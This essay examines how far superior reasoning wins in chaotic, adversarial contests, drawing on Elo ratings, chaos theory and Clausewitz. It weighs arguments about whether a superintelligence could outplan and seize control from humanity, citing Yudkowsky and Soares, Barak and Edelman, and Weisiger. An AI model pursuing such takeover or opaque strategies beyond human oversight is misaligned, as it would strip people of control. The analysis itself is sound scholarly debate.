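# How far superior reasoning confers advantage in chaotic, adversarial competition

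## The question and the terms it needs

A chess program on an ordinary laptop beats any human who plays it on equal terms, but no person or machine can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time over a long run of tosses. War, diplomacy and business lie somewhere between the two, and their position determines how much one side gains by reasoning better than the other. Soldiers have argued about this for two centuries. The question has come up again because some researchers expect superintelligence, meaning an AI system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field, and they disagree about what it could achieve against people who resist it.

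War, diplomacy and business are all forms of strategic competition, meaning contests in which each side's best action depends on what the other does and the sides' interests conflict at least in part. Two firms setting prices are in strategic competition, and so are two governments bargaining over a border, even though both would rather avoid a war. The coin is at the far end of the scale because it has no plan to outthink and each toss is independent of the last.

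### Measuring the distance from chess to the coin

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. The gap d between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. With a rating gap of 100 points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.64. A gap of 400 gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.99, because every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected score. Because this calculation uses only results, ratings reflect how often a player wins without recording the methods used.

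Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, used the spread of players' ratings to measure how much a game depends on skill rather than luck. In a game of pure luck, past results don't predict future ones, so a well-fitted rating system gives every player nearly the same rating. Ratings spread out when skill affects the results. The researchers fitted ratings to large collections of results, including 4.25 million chess games, and compared the spreads. As a benchmark, they replaced half of the chess results with coin flips.

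| Contest | Spread of ratings (standard deviation) | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed for that player to have a 75% chance of winning more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Chess, with coin flips for half the results | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 105 |

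Poker came out close to chess with three in four results decided by a coin flip. People can still make a living at poker because a professional can play several matches at once for hours a day, and a 53% win rate adds up. The last column therefore matters as much as the others when we compare these games to war. No state fights the same enemy a hundred times, so a small edge can't add up across wars in the same way. But a single war contains many engagements, and a firm makes many sales, so a small edge can add up within a war or a business.

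The scale has two weaknesses here. It describes only the people who happened to play, so a game that all humans play about equally badly would look like a game of luck until a much better player joined. The Elo formula also misleads when chance limits how often the better player can win. Duersch and colleagues also simulated a game in which the better player wins half the matches outright and a coin toss decides the rest, so the better player can never win more than 75% of matches, however large the difference in skill. Yet the formula, applied to the ratings they fitted, gives a player near the top a 95% chance of beating one near the bottom. Applying a rating gap from chess to war would overstate the advantage of skill in the same way, on a larger scale.

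### Chaos, noise and the opponent

People who say the world is too unpredictable for superior reasoning to matter much may mean any of three things, and a better reasoner can deal with each in a different way.

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, gives the example of a pendulum that hangs over three equally strong magnets. If it is released twice from what looks like the same spot, it will trace two different paths, although Newton's laws determine both. No instrument can measure the starting point precisely enough to make the second run repeat the first. Such a system has a prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average. Better measurement extends the horizon by an amount that can often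 be calculated from the mathematics of chaos.

Noise is chance variation in outcomes that neither side controls or foresees, such as whether a shell hits the headquarters tent or lands ten metres away. The line between noise and chaos is not sharp. Jörg Bewersdorff's book on the mathematics of games, *Luck, logic, and white lies*, treats dice and similar games as chaotic systems, in which small causes have large effects. In a contest, the distinction depends on whether the players can measure those causes and act on them in time. Skill helps a side that can. If nobody can, the causes are noise for everyone, and the most a reasoner can do is pick bets with good odds and make many of them.

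Competition also involves an opponent who hides information. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that each commander fully knows only his own position and learns about the enemy's from uncertain reports. An opponent can also randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random, giving each move an equal chance, will break even on average against anyone, including a superintelligence. Game theorists call this an equilibrium strategy. In a two-sided game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy, which is often randomised, guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does.

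Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the idea to war. He argues that because adversaries learn to avoid predictability, even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time. But unpredictability does not ensure this, because the average result it guarantees can be a bad one. A side in a hopeless position may randomise perfectly and still lose nearly always. Real opponents also fall short of equilibrium play. Exploitability measures this shortfall as the average gain that a perfect opponent could take from a player's departures from equilibrium, and a better reasoner would look for its advantage in those departures.

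Chess has no dice or hidden pieces, but it is extremely sensitive to detail, since a pawn one square out of place can turn a won game into a lost one. This sensitivity doesn't protect the weaker player, because both players know the position exactly and there is no measurement error to grow. The remaining uncertainty comes from the sheer number of possible continuations, which Bewersdorff counts as a separate cause from chance and unequal information, and which calculation is good at handling. The engine's record therefore shows what superior reasoning can do without the other sources of unpredictability, but not how much of the advantage survives when they return.

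The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, on whom Beyerchen draws, divided chance in a similar way a century ago. One kind, the combined effect of very many small causes, corresponds to noise and can be handled with statistics. Another, a slight cause that grows into a large effect, corresponds to chaos. The third arises because people divide the world into parts to study it, and are surprised when two parts affect each other. A staff that plans supply and diplomacy separately will blame bad luck for problems that a better-organised staff would have foreseen. Some apparent chance is therefore avoidable, though it is hard to tell in advance how much.

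### Scarce data and unequal resources

Two further limits are separate from randomness. The first is a shortage of cases to learn from. A chess program can play itself millions of times and a weather service checks its forecast every day, but wars between great powers are few, and no two start alike. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whom Beyerchen quotes, described a world where "the same antecedents never again concur, and nothing ever happens twice". The record of past wars is also poor, since commanders conceal their motives and nobody writes down many of the small accidents. A very good reasoner can learn more from a few cases than a poor one can, but there must be a point beyond which even better reasoning can learn nothing more from them. Forecasting tournaments are one way to look for that point. Their organisers grade probability forecasts by the Brier score, which is the mean squared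 error of the forecasts, so lower is better. A few people, known as superforecasters, have a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts.

The other limit is material handicap, a deficit in pieces, forces, money or time that one side starts with. Chess players speak of "odds" when one side starts without a piece. A grandmaster who starts without a queen against a beginner may still win, but a general with one battalion against ten may have no winning plan.

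Reasoning advantage here means one side's superiority in drawing conclusions and choosing actions, given the same information and resources as its opponent. A commander who wins because his spies stole the enemy's orders has an information advantage, and one who wins with three times the guns has a material advantage. Without this restriction, any victory by the side with better computers would count as a victory for reasoning, and superior reasoning would confer advantage by definition.

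Chess comes close to meeting the definition by design, since both players have equal armies, a full view of the board and the same time on the clock. Elsewhere, advantages in reasoning, information and resources are hard to separate, because a good reasoner gets better information by knowing where to send scouts and grows richer by investing well. Even in poker, where players have equal stacks of chips, part of what looks like skill at the table is research and choice of opponent beforehand. Duersch and colleagues note that stronger players more often buy statistics on their opponents and that professionals seek out weak players. In the matches they studied, the average rating gap between opponents was 1.32 times the spread of ratings in poker, against 0.66 in chess.

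The effect of superior reasoning is harder to isolate in war. Clausewitz described an enemy's power of resistance as the product of his available means and the strength of his will, "two factors which cannot be separated", and added that numbers give some estimate of the means while the will is much harder to gauge. A historian has to account for both before crediting a victory to the winner's superior reasoning. AI raises a further problem because of its speed. A machine that thinks no better than a human general, but a thousand times faster, in effect has more time to think, which is an advantage in resources under the definition used here.

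### From Clausewitz to superintelligence

Clausewitz fought in the Napoleonic wars and was still revising *On War* in the years before his death in 1831. He borrowed the word "friction" from mechanics to describe the accidents, errors and delays that make real war differ from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He gave the example of a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before night, finds no fresh horses at the post station, then meets hills and bad roads in the dark, and is glad to reach any lodging. An army faces more of these difficulties because it consists of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. Weather also causes friction, as when fog keeps a report from reaching the general or rain turns a three-hour march into one of eight. In his *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he grouped danger,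 physical effort and the state of information with these accidents as general friction.

Clausewitz thought war was the human activity most like a gambling game, but he did not dismiss clever generals. He held that friction is the reason a general needs rare qualities of mind. Experience teaches an officer what will not work, and a strong will keeps the army moving, though it also wears the army out. He distrusted theory from people who had never been to war. He compared a sound theorist to a swimming teacher who demonstrates strokes on dry land, where they look ridiculous to anyone who forgets they are meant for water. Theorists with no experience of war, he thought, are like teachers who have never swum and can teach only walking, which everyone already knows.

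Whether friction favours the better reasoner depends partly on whether one side can shift it onto the other. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, complained in the margins of his copy of Clausewitz that Clausewitz never thought of magnifying friction for the enemy. Garard (2023) replies in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* that friction is a condition of fighting, not a weapon, though an adversary may create situations that increase it. That concession matters more here than the reply, because friction that affected both sides equally would only blur the difference between them. If a side can reduce its own friction through training, or add to the enemy's through surprise, it can also gain an advantage by handling friction better.

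Beyerchen, a historian, connected this tradition with the science of chaos. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and the whole is the sum of its parts, so an analyst can solve the parts separately and add the results. War as Clausewitz describes it has neither property. A lost battle lowers morale, soldiers desert and abandon their weapons, and these losses lower morale further. The enemy reacts to every move and may try to change the rules, which is why Beyerchen insists that war is not chess. He does not claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory.

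Beyerchen's article is a persuasive reading of a book, but it contains no estimate of how fast small errors grow in an actual campaign. His description would fit an error that doubles every hour as well as one that doubles every year, though the first would leave far less room for planning. He also remarks that any good commander will try to exploit disproportionate effects, so nonlinearity may help the better reasoner as well as hinder them.

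The old dispute now extends to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "strategizing", the ability to plan for distant goals, among the powers that a superintelligence might have, and some researchers fear that such a system could seize control from humanity. Three positions have formed on whether it could.

The first view is that a large enough advantage in reasoning would be decisive, letting one side outplan any opponent in the real world much as a chess engine does on the board.

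The second view is that chaos and friction limit the value of reasoning, so that beyond some level, more of it brings little further advantage in long-range strategy. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over...*, Barak and Edelman (2022) defend this view.

The third is that the side with superior reasoning does win, but mainly because its reasoning gives it better technology, faster action and greater numbers, and only slightly because it can see far ahead.

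## The case that superior reasoning decides the outcome

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed six powers an AI system could have: strategizing, improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and making money. He thought strategizing would help a system overcome intelligent opponents.

Bostrom also described three ways a mind could be superintelligent, which Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises. It could think faster than people, consist of many smaller minds working together, or think much better. Speed and numbers are resources, so the claim that superior reasoning is decisive has to rest on better thinking. Its defenders sometimes argue from speed or numbers instead. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, calls AI beyond human ability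 "the ultimate asymmetric weapon" and illustrates this with a system that copies itself a thousand times and eventually writes a million doctoral dissertations in an hour.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, rest more of their case on reasoning itself. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. They expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players, though they can't say what moves it would make and don't think they need to.

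Yudkowsky explained why in an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak chess player trying to guess Garry Kasparov's next move can only pick the move that looks best to them, and would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. So believing that Kasparov is stronger doesn't change the forecast of any single move, but it does change the forecast of who will win. The book's companion website applies this to AI systems acting in the world in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which says that the smarter such a system is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

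The book also gives everyday examples, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Someone who buys a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, whichever numbers come up. An ice cube in hot water will melt, whatever path each molecule takes. Yudkowsky and Soares call forecasts like these "easy calls".

Critics are suspicious of the claim that the end is easier to predict than the middle, because forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. Defenders reply that scientists can make reasonable forecasts of the climate in 2100, though nobody can forecast the weather two months from now. They are right that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. But these examples all rely on something already known, such as the odds of the lottery, the physics of heat or the results of many chess games, and there is no comparable record of superintelligences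 fighting humanity.

Knowing who reasons better is not enough to predict who will win. In two-player poker, even a clearly better player is only a slight favourite in a single match, so picking the winner is little better than guessing. It is easy to predict that the better reasoner will win in war or politics only if they reward skill as reliably as chess does, which is the point in dispute.

Some critics think the argument assumes its conclusion in how it defines intelligence. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, also on the companion website, defines intelligence as whatever does the work of predicting the world and steering it towards a goal. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this merges understanding with acting, although an economist can understand markets without directing them. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*,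 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly objects that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The objection matters here because a side that steers better wins more often by definition, but only evidence can show whether a side that draws better conclusions from the same information and resources also wins more often.

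People who argue that superior reasoning decides the outcome usually cite human history. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, another essay by Yudkowsky, contrasts the claws and powerful muscles of the ruling predators of five million years ago with the three pounds of unimpressive-looking tissue in a human skull. Others point to Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred Spaniards. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that a house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans have remade the planet and driven many other species extinct.

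This is good evidence that brainpower can have enormous consequences even when its returns diminish. It is weaker evidence about a contest between two sides with equal means, because humans also had language, weapons and thousands of generations to accumulate knowledge. An unarmed person who meets a lion today gains little from being the better strategist.

### Replies to the argument from chaos

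The most common objection to this view is that the world is too chaotic for the planning it requires. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather. The essay adds that some positions are lost however well one plays, such as a chess game begun with only a king and pawns.

One reply to the argument from chaos is that it would also rule out things humans have already done. According to the argument, ambitious plans must fail because they depend on prediction, chaotic systems are common, and nobody can predict a chaotic system for long. This reasoning applies to humans as much as to AI, yet humans have built cities and flown to the moon without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead, partly by making plans that work in most weather.

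The reply answers the view that chaos makes planning useless. A more careful sceptic can say that people have already found most of the regularities a planner could use, and that what remains is largely unpredictable. Defenders respond that nobody has shown this, and that the sceptic would also have to explain why human knowledge keeps growing. These are fair points, but they don't establish how much of what people have yet to learn would help one side beat another. A new result in astronomy, for example, may add a great deal to knowledge without improving a general's chances. The reply therefore assumes that plenty of exploitable regularity remains, which needs separate evidence.

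Sotala's argument has a similar gap, though he claims less. He accepts that prediction has limits, and that for many systems predicting further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. But he points out that the existence of a limit does not show that humans are near it. He cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, which Shanteau attributes partly to their facing similar tasks repeatedly and learning quickly whether they were right. He lists stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among the poor performers.

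That list could show where a better reasoner would gain most, but it could equally show where the evidence contains little for anyone to learn. Human performance alone can't tell us which, because a person who learns nothing from bad feedback performs the same in both cases. Sotala concludes only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, not that it would win a war.

Some who stress chaos still accept that superior reasoning gives an advantage. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games to show how much room there is above human skill. Tic-tac-toe has none, because almost anyone can learn to force a draw. Chess has a lot, as engines have shown. In pinball, neither a person nor a machine can plan a shot through more than a few bounces. Even so, the page rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion that humans aided by narrow AI could compete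 with a superintelligence. It argues that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and that chaos makes the advantage of intelligence smaller than one might expect but doesn't bring it close to zero.

### How small edges add up

How much a small advantage is worth depends on the contest, and Gwern's essay is the most useful source on this point. It answers the writer Ramez Naam and others, who argued from computational complexity rather than chaos. They argued that because many problems need steeply more computing power as they get larger, a smarter AI would solve only slightly larger problems than people can, gain only slightly more from doing so, and change the world only slightly.

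Gwern disputes almost every step of this argument. He argues, for instance, that practical problems rarely need a perfect answer. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, although finding the exact shortest route is far harder. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Complexity no bar to AI*, a reader of the essay replied that complexity is still a decent guide to how hard a problem is, with some exceptions. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the argument's later steps, which move from the difficulty of problems to the rewards of solving them.

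In a competition, the reward depends on being better than the rival, so a horse that wins a race by a fraction of a second takes the whole prize. Gwern's chess example compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with Komodo, a leading engine of 2016, rated 3358. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that means a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo's chance of winning a five-game match rises to about 99.8%.

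A small advantage in each game grows little over a short match. If the better player has a 53% chance of winning each game, as in poker, they have only about a 56% chance of winning a five-game match. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, makes a similar objection: when uncertainty is great, an advantage in intelligence matters only "on average over a very long time", and might not matter in a single struggle for world domination.

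Small edges add up, but whether they do so before a contest ends depends on their size, the amount of noise and the number of separate decisions in the contest. Gwern notes that beating the stock market by 1% a year is worth a billionaire's fortune. Suppose one investor does better than another by an average of one percentage point a year, while chance moves the gap between them by fifteen points in a typical year. The average lead grows in proportion to time, and the effect of chance grows with the square root of time, so the lead takes roughly 225 years to equal the effect of chance. Even then, the better investor has about a one in six chance of being behind. With an average edge of ten points, the lead equals the effect of chance after little more than two years.

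A great strength of the argument from relative advantage is that it doesn't require the better side to be anywhere near perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that the engine evaluates as winning because it has more pieces, even though those pieces can never break through. Stockfish still beats every human. An AI system with comparable blind spots in diplomacy or logistics might still outplay a government, as long as the government couldn't steer the conflict towards them. This reply also assumes much less about undiscovered regularity than Sotala's does. It requires only some pattern that one side can use and the other can't, although an opponent who plays rock-paper-scissors at random offers no such pattern.

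### Growth and steering

Another reply to Barak and Edelman is that forecasts of a chaotic system fall back on its long-run average only if the system stays within fixed bounds, as a pinball does on its table. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on any scale that matters at present. Economic output has kept growing, so an early lead doesn't have to disappear. A side that invests well this decade may still be ahead in thirty years, even if nobody could have predicted the events in between.

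Barak answered that such a history can be split into a trend, which a fairly simple rule predicts about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part that is just noise over the long run. If so, a superintelligence would forecast the trend little better than an ordinary economist. This is a strong answer about forecasting, but competitors also change their own growth by choosing what to invest in, and two countries with equally good forecasts may grow at very different rates. Choosing investments better than an opponent is enough to outgrow it, unless the opponent can copy the results. However, the resulting lead consists of money, machines and knowledge, so superior reasoning would win by building up resources, much as the third position holds.

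The remaining reply is that a reasoner can control what it can't predict. *You can't predict a game of pinball* describes how professional players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic parts of the table. A comment on that post adds that speed, good prediction and forceful intervention can substitute for one another, so a fast enough controller can manage with poor forecasts.

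In a contest, this works for the opponent too. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023) points out that agents who react faster can cancel a clever intervention using much less intelligence, and can make themselves harder to manipulate by deciding at random. Unlike a pinball, an opponent can respond in these ways, so steering also requires only a relative edge. But that edge must cover the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and the better reasoner may not be faster.

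### What would count against the view

The AI company Mechanize responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book with an essay, which a LessWrong post reproduces under the title *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. The title's charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair when applied to the final outcome. Nobody can observe a war with a superintelligence before one exists, and if the book is right, no humans would survive to record the result.

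The premises are easier to test. The claim that Kasparov is skilled at chess is meaningful because it predicts that he will win, so repeated losses would refute it. In the same way, consider contests with hidden information, noise and adapting opponents, where both sides have equal resources. If one side's reasoning kept improving but its win rate levelled off far below 100%, that would count against the view that superior reasoning decides the outcome, at least in contests of that kind.

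Markets are another test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who knew substantially better than the market most of the time would get extremely rich extremely quickly. Since nobody does, they infer that almost nobody knows much better than the market about most share prices. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from an investment in Bank of America, but that was one company among a huge number. By the same inference, if an AI system reasoned far better than any trader and still earned no more than the traders did, prices would contain few errors that superior reasoning could find.

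Gwern argues that sceptics who claim computing resources limit what AI can do would have to show how data and algorithms affect ability, how ability affects performance across many tasks and access to further resources, and how these in turn affect economic, military and social outcomes. No general theorem about hard problems comes close to showing this. But the claim that superior reasoning would be decisive needs the same chain of evidence. Within that chain, chess is least informative about how performance on tasks leads to victory over a resisting opponent.

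## The case that chaos and friction cap what reasoning can win

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, grant much of what Yudkowsky and Soares assume. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also accept that someone will build a system far better than any living human in many fields. But they doubt that this ability would give it much of an advantage when the goal is years away and depends on what many other people do.

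### Goals that take years

They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits. Examples are winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge for a given amount of traffic, and picking shares for next week. Raising a company's market value over a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has tried it.

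A reader of their essay objected that they draw this line in the wrong place. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but nobody could be sure the outline was useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many companies, meanwhile, look only as far ahead as the next quarter, and many politicians only as far as the next election. The distinction still holds, but these examples make it much harder to say which jobs fall on which side, and Barak and Edelman's main evidence depends on sorting jobs that way.

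Barak and Edelman also argue that people who face a powerful AI with long-term goals will have AI of their own, including programs that write code, simulate decisions and search for security holes without pursuing any goal beyond the task. They therefore imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Since both firms can have equally good engineers, the comparison comes close to isolating the advantage of superior reasoning in a chief executive.

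### Skill beyond the prediction horizon

Barak and Edelman argue that better forecasting gives little advantage over long horizons, because forecasts get worse with distance until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow, but its lead shrinks with each day further ahead and is gone by the prediction horizon. They think economies behave in much the same way. They cite Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can settle and questions on which nobody beats chance. Effort improves forecasts on the questions in between, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its largest advantage.

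Chaos and friction do the most harm to elaborate plans. A plan that needs ten events to happen in turn, each 90% likely, works 35% of the time. A better planner who raises each step to 95% succeeds 60% of the time. With fifty steps, the success rates fall to 0.5% and 8%, so the better planner succeeds far more often but still nearly always fails. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that strategies with many branching moves and counter-moves are a poor fit for the real world. But a good planner would see this too, and would take a few steps at a time and revise the plan along the way.

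In its comparison of tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball, AI Impacts uses "headroom" for the gap between human ability at a task and the best possible ability. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, point out that headroom can be small either because people already do the task almost perfectly or because nobody can do it well. In these terms, Barak and Edelman's claim is that long-range strategy is more like pinball than chess.

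AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman's claim needs revising. Years are a poor measure of how far ahead a forecast looks, because systems become unpredictable at very different rates. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, for instance, but small errors in a forecast of it would probably take 100,000 years or more to grow much. Barak and Edelman also assume that once detailed prediction fails, the best remaining method is a rule of thumb that needs only modest skill. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use them, can be very hard. More intelligence would still help, though each further increase would add less.

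A cleverer rival may be the first to find the best rules of thumb, but gains no advantage if every competent executive already knows them. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems, they add, the long-run statistics themselves change unpredictably, so even a good rule of thumb may stop working without warning.

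### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman describe two ways a company could use AI to make large decisions. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human in charge can follow the reasoning and later check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would instead pursue a strategy that has no short explanation, shows no measurable progress along the way, and pays off only if the company follows it to the end. They compare this to a chess engine giving up its queen when the only justification is a tree of continuations too large for anyone to read.

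They see little or no evidence that such strategies would work in business. They also doubt that a board would follow one blindly, since people disagree so much, even in hindsight, about how well human chief executives performed. And they expect that an AI could usually explain a good strategy once it had found one, because checking an answer tends to be easier than discovering it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. Once the AI had explained its strategy, a firm run by a human could use it too.

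This depends on the human having time to listen to the explanation and having something to add. Chess is a discouraging precedent on the second point. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seems to have been no major tournament of that kind since the release of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, presumably because the human partner no longer helped. They would answer that chess lacks the unpredictability of business. That may be right, but then the human-led firm keeps up only because the chief executive's job leaves so little room to outperform a human. The comparison of the two firms therefore illustrates the claim about prediction but doesn't independently support it.

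Another of their arguments is that an AI would struggle to learn long-range strategy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward it gets. Suppose the reward comes only at the end and each step carries a 1% risk of a dead end. The learner reaches the reward in 37% of attempts that take a hundred steps, but in only one in 23,000 that take a thousand. AlphaZero could return to any position and try again, but nobody can replay a war or a decade of business. The difficulty is real, though human strategists share it. It limits how good an AI planner could become through practice, but doesn't show how the planner would compare with a human who has had even less practice.

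### Swedish leaders and their test scores

Barak and Edelman cite *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that long-range decisions reward intelligence less. The study matched Swedish men's occupations with their scores on the army's enlistment tests. The men were born between 1951 and 1980, and nearly all took the tests at 18 or 19, so their later careers can't have affected the results. The cognitive test measures something close to IQ on a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.1 among Swedish men. Army psychologists also interviewed everyone who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score based on traits such as social maturity, perseverance and tolerance of stress.

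| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
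| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |

Politicians and heads of firms, whom Barak and Edelman classify as the people who make long-range decisions, score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and lawyers. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population, but the heads of the largest firms are only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top fifth. Barak and Edelman also find it implausible that companies are choosing badly, given how much they pay these executives.

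The top 0.1% is too strict a standard, since the academic economists don't meet it either. The data include only 248 of them, few enough that all could have come from the top 0.1%, yet nobody would conclude that economics makes little use of intelligence.

Another explanation, from AI Impacts, is that chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma. The leadership scores, which Barak and Edelman leave out, fit this well. The heads of the largest firms have the highest leadership score in the table and the economists the lowest. The two scores correlate only weakly (0.34) among Swedish men in general, so few people are outstanding on both. A board that wants both will usually have to accept a little less of each. An AI developer might not face the same trade-off.

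Barak and Edelman have a harder time explaining the differences among leaders. The head of a larger firm has to reckon with more people and, presumably, plan further ahead. Yet leaders' cognitive scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, and with political rank, from 5.9 for municipal councillors to 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. Larger firms may simply have their pick of candidates, but nothing in these figures suggests that intelligence matters less in bigger jobs. The figures also don't show whether a cleverer chief executive gets better results than a less clever one in the same post, and the argument depends on that comparison.

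### An enemy who prepares

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks what a country would gain in war by being the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. He argues that this gain is capped, largely because an enemy, unlike the weather, tries to defeat the forecaster.

He argues that better decisions would help less than people expect, partly because opponents are unpredictable. Leaders who outwit an equal also usually take a risk that nobody can properly judge beforehand, as Germany did in France in 1940. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Against a prepared defence, with troops dispersed under cover and ready to trade ground for time, it might find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. He thinks AGI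 would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in cyberwar. Even there, defenders can cut critical systems off from outside networks, and he knows of no reliable way around that.

Faster decisions face other obstacles. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the enemy's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would constantly need replacement weapons, and its factories would limit what it could do. Nuclear weapons set a firmer limit. Weisiger can hardly imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike as long as these weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one getting through would be intolerable. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee the political result. The United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't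 impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger suspects AI propaganda would make imposing a government harder, because people who recognised it would resist more.

Some of these points support a cap more strongly than others. Attacking a prepared defence brings heavy losses for any army, but a side that loses a little less each time may win a long war of attrition. Counter-innovation protects the weaker reasoner only if that side can work out a defence before the damage is done. Weisiger accepts that the benefits of AI could be significant, and he expects the gap to widen between armies that use it effectively and those that don't. He mainly claims that two advanced militaries would be more evenly matched than talk of wonder weapons suggests.

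The nuclear argument is stronger because a government doesn't need to outthink its opponent if it can keep a few missiles hidden. Better reasoning might eventually make the missiles easier to find, and Weisiger lists this among the proposed wonder weapons, but an attacker would have to be almost certain it had found them all. The political argument is narrower than it looks because it applies to a state that wants to govern the people it has defeated. Much of it wouldn't apply to an attacker, whether human or AI, that didn't need their cooperation.

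### How close people are to the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI far outperforms people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real-world tasks depend on speed in this way. They say many other tasks have "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that skilled people are already close to the limit this sets.

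On this basis, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own interests. They stress self-interest because tests of AI persuasion often require little sacrifice. One evaluation asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do without any persuasion. They admit that the predictions are imprecise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience or misjudged probabilities. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so conclusions about war need another source.

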